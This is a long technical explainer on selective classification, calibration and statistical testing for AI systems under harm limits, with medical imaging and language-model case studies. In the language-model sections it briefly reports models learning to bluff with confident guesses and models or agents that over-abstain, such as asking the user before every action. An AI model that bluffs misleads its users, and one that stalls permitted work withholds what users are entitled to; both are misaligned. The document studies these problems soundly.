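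A perfect ranking would do much better. The network got 93.5% of the images right, so a system with a perfect ranking could decide all of those, refer the other 6.5% and make no errors. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) attribute the gap between real and perfect curves to five causes: inherently ambiguous cases, a model too weak for the task, poor ranking, too little data, and practical problems such as a change in the data. They found that the usual ways of recalibrating a model's probabilities do little to close the gap, because they rescale the scores without changing their order. A deployer who needs fewer referrals at the same error rate probably needs a better model or a better measure of uncertainty.

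Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, but that area includes levels of coverage that a deployer would never use. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning, also reports the error rates at 80% and 90% coverage. These figures are more useful to an organisation that knows how many cases its staff can handle.

The curve also leaves out the referred cases, but a harm limit usually applies to everyone. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) uses a measure called generalized risk, the share of all images that the system decides incorrectly. It is about 0.7% in the last row of the table. To get the total error rate, the deployer must add the errors that people make on the 21.4% of images referred to them.

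### Adding the errors that people make

The combined constraint is:

coverage × automatic error rate + (1 − coverage) × human error rate ≤ limit

The automatic error rate is the share of decided cases that the system gets wrong, and the human error rate is the share of referred cases that people get wrong. Rearranging gives the highest automatic error rate allowed:

allowed automatic error rate = (limit − (1 − coverage) × human error rate) ÷ coverage

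Suppose the limit on errors is 0.5% of all cases, and people get 1% of referred cases wrong. If the system decides 80% of cases and refers the rest, human errors make up 0.2% of all cases, which leaves 0.3% for the system. The system can therefore get at most 0.375% of the cases it decides wrong (0.3% ÷ 80%). If it decides only 50% of cases, human errors use up the entire limit, and the system can't make any errors.

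| Coverage | People err on 0.2% | People err on 1% | People err on 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 0.533% | 0.444% | 0.333% |
| 80% | 0.575% | 0.375% | 0.125% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0% | impossible |

If people are more accurate than the limit requires, each case referred to them raises the error rate the system can have on the cases it keeps. If they are less accurate, each referral lowers that rate, and if too many cases are referred, even a perfect system could not meet the limit. More human review can therefore make the combined process less safe, though reviewers who fall short of the limit may still help if the system would do even worse on the cases it refers.

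Suppose a system has an error rate of 0.2% on the 80% of cases where it is most confident and 2.2% on the rest. Without referrals, its total error rate is 0.6%, which is over the 0.5% limit. If it refers the other 20% to people and they get 1% of them wrong, the total falls to 0.36%. But those cases may be hard for people too. If people get 3% of them wrong, the total rises to 0.76%, which is worse than without referrals. The total meets the limit only if people get at most 1.7% of the referred cases wrong.

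The human error rate in this calculation has to come from the referred cases, because an average over all cases will usually be too low. Nash and colleagues warn that radiologists who no longer see straightforward normal X-rays may tire more, make more errors, and lose their sense of what normal looks like. They suggest more frequent breaks and mixing some normal X-rays back into the radiologists' work. Both measures use up some of the time the system saves, so a deployer should subtract that time when estimating the benefit.

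### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

A deployer who tries many thresholds on the same test data may pick one that looks safe only by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method guards against this. It takes a labelled sample that the model hasn't trained on, picks a threshold, and calculates an upper confidence bound on the error rate among the cases that score above it. If the bound is below the limit, the method tries a looser threshold, and otherwise a stricter one. With 5,000 images, the search takes 13 steps. For 99.9% confidence in the final result, the method allows each step's bound only a thirteenth of the total 0.1% chance of being wrong.

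*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) generalised this approach. Its method assumes that every threshold breaks the limit and keeps only those for which the data refute this. If it tests thresholds from strictest to loosest and stops at the first one that fails, it needs no correction for the number tried. It can also enforce several limits at once, such as one on errors and one on referrals. In one test with two limits and a stated confidence of 90%, the chosen settings broke a limit in 10% of runs, as designed.

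In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) give a weaker guarantee, which is that the error rate stays within the limit on average over all the samples a deployer might have drawn. They tested the method on images of gut polyps, with a limit of 10% on the share of each polyp that the system misses. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the miss rate averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, the miss rate exceeded 10% in about 45% of the splits. A deployer sets a threshold from one sample, so the stronger guarantee of Learn then Test seems the better choice for a ceiling on serious harm.

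Conformal risk control also requires an error measure that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. The error rate among decided cases can rise. If a system gets one of ten cases wrong and a stricter threshold removes a correct one, the rate goes from 10% to 11%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the guarantee to this rate by adding an allowance that depends on how far the threshold moves when one case is dropped from the sample. If it moves by up to five places in the ranking on average, the allowance is about 1 percentage point for a sample of 1,000 and 0.1 points for 10,000. With a target of 0.5%, the guaranteed rates would be 1.5% and 0.6%. A simpler solution is to limit the share of all cases that the system both decides and gets wrong. That share never rises as the system abstains more, and the combined constraint requires it anyway.

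These methods work with any model, although a poor one may have to abstain on almost every case. They work on average across all patients, but not necessarily within each group, and they don't account for the people who take the referrals.

Their most important condition is that future cases resemble the sample. Suppose a hospital sets its threshold when 90% of the X-rays the system decides come from a new scanner and 10% from an old one. The error rate is 0.1% for the new scanner's X-rays and 4% for the old one's, so the average is 0.49%, just within a limit of 0.5%. If the old scanner's share rises to 30%, the average becomes 1.27%, even with the same model and threshold. The system may not abstain more often, because a model can be confident and wrong about unfamiliar images.

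A separate detector for unfamiliar inputs can help. The one in *Learn then Test* flagged more than 99% of photographs from a different collection, but gradual changes in patients or equipment are harder to spot. They can also go unnoticed for a long time because nobody checks the cases that the system decides alone. Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that the AI has cleared.

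### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

Rule-out systems clear the cases they score as lowest-risk and leave the rest to people. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) simulated such a system on 114,229 screening mammograms from a single centre. Breast cancer followed within a year in 864 cases, or 0.76%. The researchers scored every mammogram with Mirai, an open-source model that estimates cancer risk, and compared two thresholds. Radiologists had already read every mammogram, so the researchers knew which cancers in the cleared group the radiologists had caught.

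| | Clearing 36% | Clearing 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms left unread | 41,127 | 85,220 |
| Cancers among them | 49 | 223 |
| Cancers among them that radiologists had caught | 30 | 141 |
| Women without cancer who would avoid a recall | 2,444 | 5,803 |
| Cancers that radiologists had missed in the other mammograms | 129 | 66 |

Only 30 of the 49 cancers that the model missed at the lower threshold count against the system, because the radiologists also missed the other 19, and those women would have been no better off without it. Bernstein and colleagues still estimate that clearing 36% would cause no net increase in missed cancers. They assume that radiologists with fewer mammograms to read, and a higher share of cancers among them, would find 30% of the 129 cancers they had missed, or about 39, which would more than offset the 30.

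Bernstein and colleagues say the 30% is only illustrative and the true rate is unknown. The system breaks even at 23%. If radiologists found only 10% more cancers, the system would lead to 17 fewer being found overall. Only a trial in which radiologists read the reduced workload can measure the true rate. Their extra alertness could also lead them to recall more healthy women.

Clearing 75% of mammograms fails to meet the harm limit even if radiologists found all 66 of the cancers they had missed in the remaining mammograms, because 75 more women would still have a missed cancer than under present practice. The 75% threshold comes from Youden's J, a common formula for choosing the score at which sensitivity plus specificity is highest, which doesn't include a harm limit. Raising the share cleared from 36% to 75% spares radiologists 44,093 readings but misses 111 cancers that they had caught,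 or one for about every 400 readings. If a reading takes two minutes, that saves about 13 hours of work per missed cancer, which seems worthwhile only if radiologists can use the time to prevent more harm elsewhere.

### Chest X-rays that AI reports alone

The most sensitive chest X-ray systems have low specificity, but this matters less when the AI only clears normal X-rays, because a radiologist would have read the flagged ones anyway. False alarms then mainly reduce the work the system saves.

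Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, pooled 11 studies and found an average sensitivity of 97.8%. They rate the certainty of this evidence as low, because the results vary widely and five of the studies have a high risk of bias. Two of the studies show how little sensitivity alone says about the patients whom a system clears:

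| | Danish hospitals (Plesner and colleagues) | General population in India (Subramanian and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1,529 | 1,012,851 |
| Share that were abnormal | 72% | 0.3% |
| Sensitivity | 99.1% | 66.7% |
| Share of X-rays cleared | 8.5% | 99.8% |
| Share of cleared X-rays that were abnormal | 7.7% | 0.1% |

The Danish system missed only ten of 1,100 abnormal X-rays, but it cleared just 130 patients, so one in 13 of those it cleared had an abnormality. The Indian system missed a third of all abnormal X-rays, yet only one in 1,000 of the patients it cleared had one. The Indian system would therefore do better under a limit on the risk to each cleared patient, and the Danish system under a limit on the share of abnormal X-rays missed. If only 10% of patients had abnormal X-rays, about one in 250 of the patients the Danish system cleared would have an abnormality.

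In the Danish study, the radiologists' reports had a sensitivity of only 72.3%, so the AI missed far fewer abnormalities than current practice did. But this comparison may overstate the AI's advantage, since a radiologist can see a minor abnormality and leave it out of the report as irrelevant. The definition of "normal" also affects how much work the system saves. If the system has to treat every harmless sign of old age as abnormal, it will clear few elderly patients.

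The most favourable result comes from Moscow, where a system cleared 54.8% of 575,549 X-rays, missed 290 abnormal ones and reduced costs by 43.7%. The review lists no false positives among more than 315,000 normal X-rays, which is hard to believe. It calculates these counts from the study's reported metrics, and the two papers share a first author. The review also describes a proposal for two AI products to read each X-ray, with a radiologist stepping in if either finds something, and predicts that this will eliminate clinically significant errors. That would require the products never to miss the same abnormality, which is unlikely if they were trained on similar images.

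The law may require a person to handle some cases, whatever the system's error rate. A product from the company Oxipit has European approval to report normal chest X-rays autonomously, but Nash and colleagues explain that British radiation rules require a human to sign every report. Autonomous reporting is therefore illegal in the United Kingdom.

### Language models that decline to answer

A language model can abstain by saying that it doesn't know, but most tests discourage it from doing so. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess can only help. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this teaches models to bluff. They propose stating a confidence target t in each question. A correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns none, and a wrong answer loses:

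penalty = t ÷ (1 − t)

With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. At 90% confidence, the expected gain and loss from answering are both 0.9 points, so answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above 90%. This is Chow's rule again, with a referral threshold of 1 − t. A deployer who wants a model to refer every case with more than a 1% chance of error would set a target of 99% and a penalty of 99 points. The scoring rewards accurate confidence estimates, but doesn't give the model the ability to make them.

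AbstentionBench (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models abstain when a question has no good answer, for example because it leaves out necessary information or rests on a false premise. Across 20 models and 20 datasets, larger models were hardly better at this than smaller ones. Training models to reason step by step reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. Those models are now old, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model which solves harder problems will also recognise when it can't solve one.

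Models can also abstain too much, like the voice assistant described earlier or an agent that asks its user before every action.

A deployer can decide when the system abstains instead of leaving that decision to the model. In *Multimodal large language models for bladder tumor detection in cystoscopy*, Prat, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) asked four of OpenAI's GPT-5 models for the probability that an image of the inside of a bladder showed cancer, then applied thresholds themselves. They set the penalty for a miss at 2, a false alarm at 1 and a referral at 0.15. If the probabilities were accurate, Chow's rule would be to clear images below 7.5%, flag those above 85% and refer the rest. The best thresholds they found for GPT-5 by trial were close, at 5% and 85%.

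GPT-5 got 86.7% of all images right. Under these thresholds it decided 62% of them and got 98.1% of those right. The referrals were well chosen, since about 174 of its 191 errors were among the images it referred, and it would have been wrong on about a third of those images. GPT-5-Mini, with a simpler prompt, decided 84% of images and got 94.5% of those right. With the penalties the researchers used, GPT-5 does slightly better, but with the same thresholds GPT-5-Mini would be the better choice if the penalty for a referral were more than about 0.2. For GPT-5-Nano, the smallest model, referring every image gave the lowest penalty.

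The assumed harm of each kind of error deserves more scrutiny than the choice of model. A missed bladder cancer is surely more than twice as bad as a false alarm. If it were 20 times as bad, the system should clear only images with a probability of cancer below 0.75%, and many more would go to a urologist. The reported accuracy is somewhat inflated because it includes the images that the researchers used to set the thresholds. The images came from only 23 patients, so they are far from independent, and the statistical guarantees described above wouldn't apply to new patients.

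## How accurate the stated probabilities must be

Rules for referring cases to people rely on the system's probabilities, which are never exactly right. The limit on acceptable harm determines how accurate they must be, though deployers often ask for "good calibration" without saying how good.

Suppose a system may clear cases on its own as long as no more than 1% of them turn out to be hazardous. The calibration gap is the difference between the true rate of hazardous cases in this group and the average probability that the system gave them. So:

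true rate among cleared cases = mean predicted rate + calibration gap

allowed gap = limit − mean predicted rate

If the mean prediction is 0.6%, the allowed gap is 0.4 percentage points. Out of 100,000 cleared cases, that mean implies 600 hazardous ones, and the limit allows 1,000.

The allowed gap shrinks as the system clears more cases. If a looser threshold raises the mean prediction to 0.9%, only 0.1 percentage points remain. A poorly calibrated system can therefore meet the limit if it clears only cases with very low predictions. Only underestimates of risk use up the allowed gap. Overestimates send more cases to human reviewers than necessary, which takes up reviewers' time.

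### Why average calibration error can mislead

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort predictions into bins, find the difference between the mean prediction and the observed rate in each bin, and average the differences:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |observed rate − mean prediction|

Expected calibration error (ECE) is often computed with ten bins of equal width, so the first bin covers every prediction from 0 to 10%. A threshold of 1% lies inside that bin, so errors on either side of the threshold can cancel out. Suppose a system gives half its cases a 0.5% probability of being hazardous when 3% of them are, and the other half a 5% probability when 2.5% are. The mean prediction and the true rate are both 2.75%, so the ECE is zero. But if the system clears every case below 1%, then 3% of the cleared cases are hazardous, three times the 1% limit.

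ECE also measures gaps in absolute terms, so large relative errors look small when probabilities are tiny, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out. A system that predicts 0.1% when the true rate is 1% understates the risk tenfold, yet its ECE is only 0.9 percentage points.

*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) describes two further problems. A system that gives every case the base rate is perfectly calibrated but can't tell cases apart. ECE can also jump after a trivial change in the predictions. For example, there might be two equally common kinds of case, one always hazardous and one never hazardous. A system that gives both a 50% probability of being hazardous has an ECE of zero. If it instead gives the hazardous kind 50.1% and the safe kind 49.9%, its ECE without bins is 49.9 points, even though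 the predictions have barely changed and are now more useful.

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests that cautious users look at the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin. But a bin with few cases can have a large gap by chance, and *Socrates Loss* (2026) warns against relying on this measure alone.

*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) proposes cutoff calibration error, which is a better fit for threshold decisions. For any range of scores, the gap can be multiplied by the share of cases in that range, and the cutoff error is the largest such product across all possible ranges. If the system clears 80% of cases and the allowed gap is 0.4 points, a cutoff error of at most 0.32 points (80% of 0.4) is enough. If it clears only 20%, the figure is 0.08 points. Unlike ECE, cutoff error can be estimated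 reliably from a finite sample. A deployer with one fixed threshold can instead measure the gap directly among the cases below it.

### Why low thresholds need finer calibration

Miscalibration changes a decision only when the prediction and the true probability fall on opposite sides of the threshold. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives the example of a forecaster who predicts a 40% chance of rain when the true chance is 20%, and 60% when it is 80%. The expected calibration error is 20 points, but someone who takes an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not makes the same choices as they would if they knew the true chances.

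When the two do fall on opposite sides, the extra loss depends on how far the true probability is from the threshold. Let a false alarm cost 1 and a miss cost M, so that the best threshold is t = 1 ÷ (1 + M). For a case with true probability q, clearing it costs q × M on average and flagging it costs 1 − q. The difference is q × (1 + M) − 1, so a decision on the wrong side costs:

extra loss, in false alarms = |q − t| ÷ t

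The division by t makes calibration errors much more expensive at low thresholds.

| Threshold | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Extra loss from clearing a case 2 points above the threshold | Largest error in a probability that keeps the extra loss within 0.1 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.04 | 5 points |
| 10% | 9 | 0.2 | 1 point |
| 1% | 99 | 2 | 0.1 points |

A probability therefore needs to be 50 times as accurate at a 1% threshold as at a 50% threshold to keep the loss equally small.

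A deployer who knows roughly how wrong the probabilities may be can also adjust the threshold. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) calculates the threshold that minimizes the largest possible extra loss compared with the best threshold in hindsight. An intended threshold of 1% should stay at 1% if the probabilities are off by less than one percentage point, and fall to 0.5% if they may be off by 1.5 points. If they may be off by two points or more, the system should flag everything.

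This rule balances misses against false alarms. A ceiling on each person's risk requires more caution, because a case with a predicted risk of 1% and an error of 0.4 percentage points could have a true risk of 1.4%. To keep everyone's risk below 1%, the deployer has to subtract the full error from the ceiling and clear only cases with a predicted risk below 0.6%.

### The same score on different machines

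Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, tested a commercial AI system on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. The system scores each mammogram from 0 to 100. The researchers first chose one threshold for all three makes of device, then a separate threshold for each make.

| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged at the shared threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
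| Sensitivity at that threshold | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Separate threshold | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Flagged at the separate threshold | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Sensitivity at that threshold | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |

Radiologists had found slightly more cancers per 1,000 women on Philips devices than on Siemens devices, so healthier patients don't explain the low scores on Philips devices. Blum and colleagues suspect that the system had too little training on Philips images. An executive at the system's maker said most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic devices. The system was nevertheless licensed for all three makes of device in the study, and the screening programme didn't know at first that the scores differed between them.

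Separate thresholds cut the overall share of mammograms flagged from 18.6% to 12.7%, but the system still missed eight of the 35 cancers on Philips devices. With so few cancers, the sensitivities are uncertain. The researchers also chose and tested the thresholds on the same mammograms, which probably makes the separate thresholds look better than they would on new patients.

### Recalibration and changes in the base rate

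Recalibration converts a system's scores into more accurate probabilities by comparing them with known outcomes. The simplest correction multiplies the odds of every prediction by the same number. It is the right one when hazardous cases become more or less common but otherwise look the same:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds)

Suppose the base rate of hazardous cases rises from 1% to 3% while the system's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The odds that a cleared case is hazardous roughly triple. If 0.6% of a group of cleared cases were hazardous before, about 1.8% are now, which exceeds the 1% limit.

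Developers sometimes cause this problem themselves. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts dangerous swellings of the heart's arteries in patients with Kawasaki disease. The developers had added extra copies or examples of the rare outcome to the training data, and the model predicted about 18 times as many cases as occurred. A single correction brought the ratio of observed to predicted cases to 1.00, but the ratio's 95% confidence interval ran from 0.5 to 2, so the true rate could still be 1.2%, twice the mean prediction of 0.6%.

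A correction to the average also leaves the spread of predictions unchanged. The calibration slope measures this spread and is 1 when the spread is right. When the slope is below 1, low predictions are too low and high ones too high. *Reply to ‘Interpreting the clinical utility and generalizability’* reports how a model of surgical risks performed at new hospitals. After recalibration, its average predictions were about right and the slope for deaths was close to 1, but the slopes for two complications ranged from 0.48 to 0.88. If a model with a slope of 0.5 is right about patients at 10% risk, patients it puts at 0.5% have a true risk of about 2.3%, so a system that used it to clear low-risk cases would be relying on predictions several times too low.

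Two common methods can correct the spread. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, while isotonic regression can fit any series of steps that never goes down. Rossellini and colleagues prove a limit on isotonic regression's cutoff error for a given amount of data, and give an example in which Platt scaling stays miscalibrated no matter how much data it is fitted to. Isotonic regression seems safer when there are many hazardous cases to learn from, but with only a few, its steps may follow chance patterns.

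### Calibration within groups

If each group has to meet the limit separately, the deployer also has to measure the calibration gap in each group. Suppose the mean prediction for cleared cases is 0.6% in both of two groups, but the true rate is 0.5% in the larger group, which makes up 90% of those cases, and 1.5% in the smaller one. The system is calibrated overall, but the smaller group is over the 1% limit.

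Rothblum and Yona found a similar problem in a model that predicts death after a brain injury. The model was much less well calibrated for patients who had been short of oxygen, and for them, using it at some thresholds was worse than treating everyone or no one. A more cautious threshold, which allowed for errors of 20 points, removed almost all of this harm. But in their other tests, allowing for too much error made a well-calibrated model less useful.

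Multicalibration extends the requirement to many overlapping groups, such as older women or patients scanned on one make of device. Someone still has to choose the groups, and each group needs enough cases to measure its calibration.

### Language models

A language model's confidence can be measured by the probability it assigns to the words of its answer (token probability) or by the confidence it states when asked. Commercial models often provide only stated confidence. Studies disagree about which measure is better, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that the result can depend on how researchers make the comparison, even for identical answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that models without calibration training tend to state only a few values. This is a drawback when limits are strict, because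 a deployer has few thresholds to choose from if the model almost always gives 90%, 95% or 99%.

Training that makes models more useful often makes them overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open-weight models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. This training and the chat format together raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions by about five points, but they also raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of token probabilities by 15.8 points. The models were also, on average, 16 to 27 points more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's. Presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for its confidence is therefore a simple way to reduce overconfidence.

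Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers has a similar effect, because it gives a model no reason to express doubt. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that this training raised one model's average confidence from 88% to above 98% and made its overconfidence worse. The reward can also include the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A model then gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) finds that small models trained this way are well calibrated.

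More accurate models aren't necessarily better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them impossible to answer without inside knowledge, and the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated. The two best Brier scores were both 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. Five models did worse than guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time, which scores 0.1875.

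Three studies from autumn 2026 show how much the gap varies by task. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models to read charts. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether models could match texts to the ages of their authors. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked a model for the chance of resolving each of 100 open mathematical conjectures.

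| Task | Model | Mean stated confidence | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading charts | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Reading charts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 84.3% |
| Matching texts to ages | GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 63% |
| Matching texts to ages | Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 94% |
| Open conjectures | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 61.7% | 10.3% |

On the charts, two models with almost the same stated confidence had error rates of 2.9% and 15.7%. Even the better one made errors 0.8 percentage points more often than its confidence implied. That is twice the gap allowed in the 1% example, although with 102 questions the difference could easily be chance. On the conjectures, the model's probabilities were far too high, but they tended to be higher for the problems it went on to solve, so they were still useful for ranking the problems.

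Whether a model can meet a strict error limit depends on the answers it is most confident about. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) asked models to predict whether they would refuse a request and to rate their confidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an ECE of 1.7 points, which the paper calls near-perfect. But it made 85.4% of its predictions at the highest confidence level, and 1.7% of those were wrong, which would exceed a 1% limit. Llama 405B was wrong 23.7% of the time at that level. GPT-5.2 made 80% of its errors there, so referring only its less confident predictions to a person would miss most of its errors.

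A model's internal activity may give a better estimate of whether its answer is right than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that this activity contains a well-calibrated estimate, which is almost unrelated to the stated confidence. Deployers need access to the model's internals to read this estimate. Those without access can treat stated confidence as a raw score and recalibrate it on labelled cases from their own task.

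### Doing without calibration

A system doesn't need calibrated probabilities to meet a single limit on harm at one fixed threshold. The deployer can instead count errors in a labelled sample, as the methods with a guarantee do. *LEC* (2025) sets thresholds for language models this way. The system's scores can be on any scale, as long as cases with lower scores are safer on average. For this purpose, counting errors is simpler and more convincing than inferring the error rate from probabilities.

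But the count applies only to the threshold and mix of cases in the sample. If a miss is twice as harmful as the deployer thought, they can calculate the new threshold directly from calibrated probabilities, but with an uncalibrated score they have to go back to the labelled cases to find it. A doctor also can't tell patients what an uncalibrated score of 23 out of 100 means for them.

Calibrated probabilities also let a deployer estimate the harm from a decision rule before using it. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) includes this property in its definition of calibration for decisions. If the mean prediction among cleared cases rises from 0.6% to 0.9%, the deployer can tell that the margin is shrinking before anyone checks the outcomes. This warning works only while the probabilities stay calibrated. On an unfamiliar device, as in the Swiss study, the scores may fall while the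 risk stays the same.

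## How much testing shows that the limit is met

Testing a system on a labelled sample gives an observed error rate, which can differ by chance from the true rate over all the cases the system will meet. A harm limit applies to the true rate. Suppose Classifier A is allowed to miss at most 1% of hazardous cases, and it misses none in a test of 100. A classifier that misses 2%, twice the allowed rate, would also miss none in 13% of such tests. The team should therefore compare the limit with the upper confidence bound, the highest miss rate still compatible with the results. With no misses in 100 hazardous cases, the bound is about 3%, which is above the 1% limit.

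### The rule of three

If a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

A system that fails at a rate above 3 ÷ n has less than a 5% chance of getting through n trials without a failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets a limit L therefore takes about 3 ÷ L trials without a failure. The 3 becomes 4.6 for 99% confidence and 9.2 for 99.99%.

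Every failure in the test raises the number of trials needed. These figures are for 95% confidence:

| Failures in the test | Trials needed for a limit of 1% | For 2×10⁻⁴ | For 10⁻⁶ | Observed rate as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 15,000 | 3.0 million | 0% |
| 1 | 470 | 23,700 | 4.7 million | 21% |
| 2 | 630 | 31,500 | 6.3 million | 32% |
| 5 | 1,050 | 52,600 | 10.5 million | 48% |
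| 10 | 1,700 | 84,800 | 17 million | 59% |
| 100 | 11,800 | 590,000 | 118 million | 85% |

A test that allows no failures is the shortest one that can show a limit is met, but it rejects many good systems. A classifier with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the allowed 1%, has only a 22% chance of catching all 300 hazardous cases. A team that expects a few misses should plan a longer test and decide its length in advance. The team also needs fresh cases for each new version. If it tests five versions that are all exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one passes is 23%.

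Only hazardous cases count as trials for a miss rate. If 1% of cases are hazardous, a team has to label about 30,000 decisions from ordinary use to find 300 hazardous ones. Collecting hazardous cases separately takes much less labeling, but Bibiza‐Freiwald, Vach and Zapf (2025) warn in *A Seamless Design for the Combination of a Case–Control and a Cohort* that medical studies built this way often overestimate accuracy, because the collected cases tend to be more extreme than those doctors normally see. Dong and colleagues want tests to follow the operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input comes up in use.

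The trials must also be independent. Fifteen thousand images of the same 50 signs are much closer to 50 trials than to 15,000. The labels' error rate must also be lower than the limit, since a team can't check a limit of 2 in 10,000 with labels that are wrong in 10 of every 10,000 cases.

### Sample sizes when some errors are expected

The study that rejected even the best sore-throat rule may simply have been too small. Korevaar and colleagues work out how many children it would have needed if the rule's true sensitivity was 92%. The usual formula for a 95% one-sided bound and a 90% chance of passing is:

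n = (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.28 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the minimum sensitivity (0.85) and p₁ is the expected sensitivity (0.92), which gives 179 infected children. At the base rate of 35%, the study needs 179 ÷ 0.35, or about 511 children. (The paper prints this as 179 × 0.35, which would be 63.) Testing specificity takes only 76 uninfected children, assuming its true value is 95%, and a group of 511 would include more than 300.

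The required sample size depends heavily on the gap between the expected sensitivity and the minimum. If the rule's true sensitivity were 88%, the study would need about 1,120 infected children and 3,200 children in all. Few researchers do this calculation. Korevaar and colleagues cite a review of 126 studies of diagnostic accuracy in which no more than 11% justified their sample size.

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) works through a stricter example, a system that recognises stop signs. The system may miss at most 0.2% of them, and the developers want 99.99% confidence that it meets this limit. They can accept the system only if it misses fewer than 149 of 100,000 test images of stop signs, although 0.2% of 100,000 is 200.

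They then allow for use outside the conditions of the test, such as a car that crosses from Germany into France. If this accounts for 0.05% of images, and the developers assume the worst, that the system fails on every one, the limit for the rest becomes:

(0.002 − 0.0005) ÷ (1 − 0.0005) ≈ 0.0015

This cuts the acceptable misses in 100,000 images to about 105. The assumption is harsh, but the developers have no basis for a better one without tests in those conditions. Under this assumption, if 0.2% of use fell outside the tested conditions, even a perfect test result couldn't show that the system meets its limit.

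Pai derives a sample size for the aircraft sign detector by another route. Half the gap between the highest miss rate per image that meets the limit (12.4%) and the one Pai specifies (10%) is the tolerance ε, 1.2 percentage points. Pai accepts a chance δ of 1 in 1,000 that the measured and true rates differ by more than this. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any error rate, then gives the number of independent images:

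n ≥ ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ (2ε²) = ln(2,000) ÷ (2 × 0.012²) ≈ 26,393

The 10% target for single images needs more trials than the 15,000 that the rule of three gives for the limit of 2×10⁻⁴ on missed signs. This is partly because Pai asks for 99.9% confidence, and partly because Hoeffding's inequality has to cover the worst case, an error rate of 50%, at which results vary most. If the network missed 10% of the test images, an exact calculation would need fewer than 2,000 of them to show with 99.9% confidence that the true rate is below 12.4%. The inequality is impractical for rare failures, because a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ would require 380 million trials.

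The two figures also apply to different things, since Pai's images test whether the network meets its target, while the 15,000 trials are whole approaches to signs and test the system. But images from one approach aren't independent, so strictly the developers need images from 26,393 separate approaches. If they recorded those approaches in full, they could test the limit on missed signs directly, at 95% confidence, and pass with up to one missed sign.

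### Why tests can't reach the lowest rates

Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this limit would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 copies running at once. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concludes that testing can't measure such low rates. Running several versions of a program side by side doesn't solve the problem, because the calculated failure rate then depends on the versions failing independently, which tests can't establish at such low rates either.

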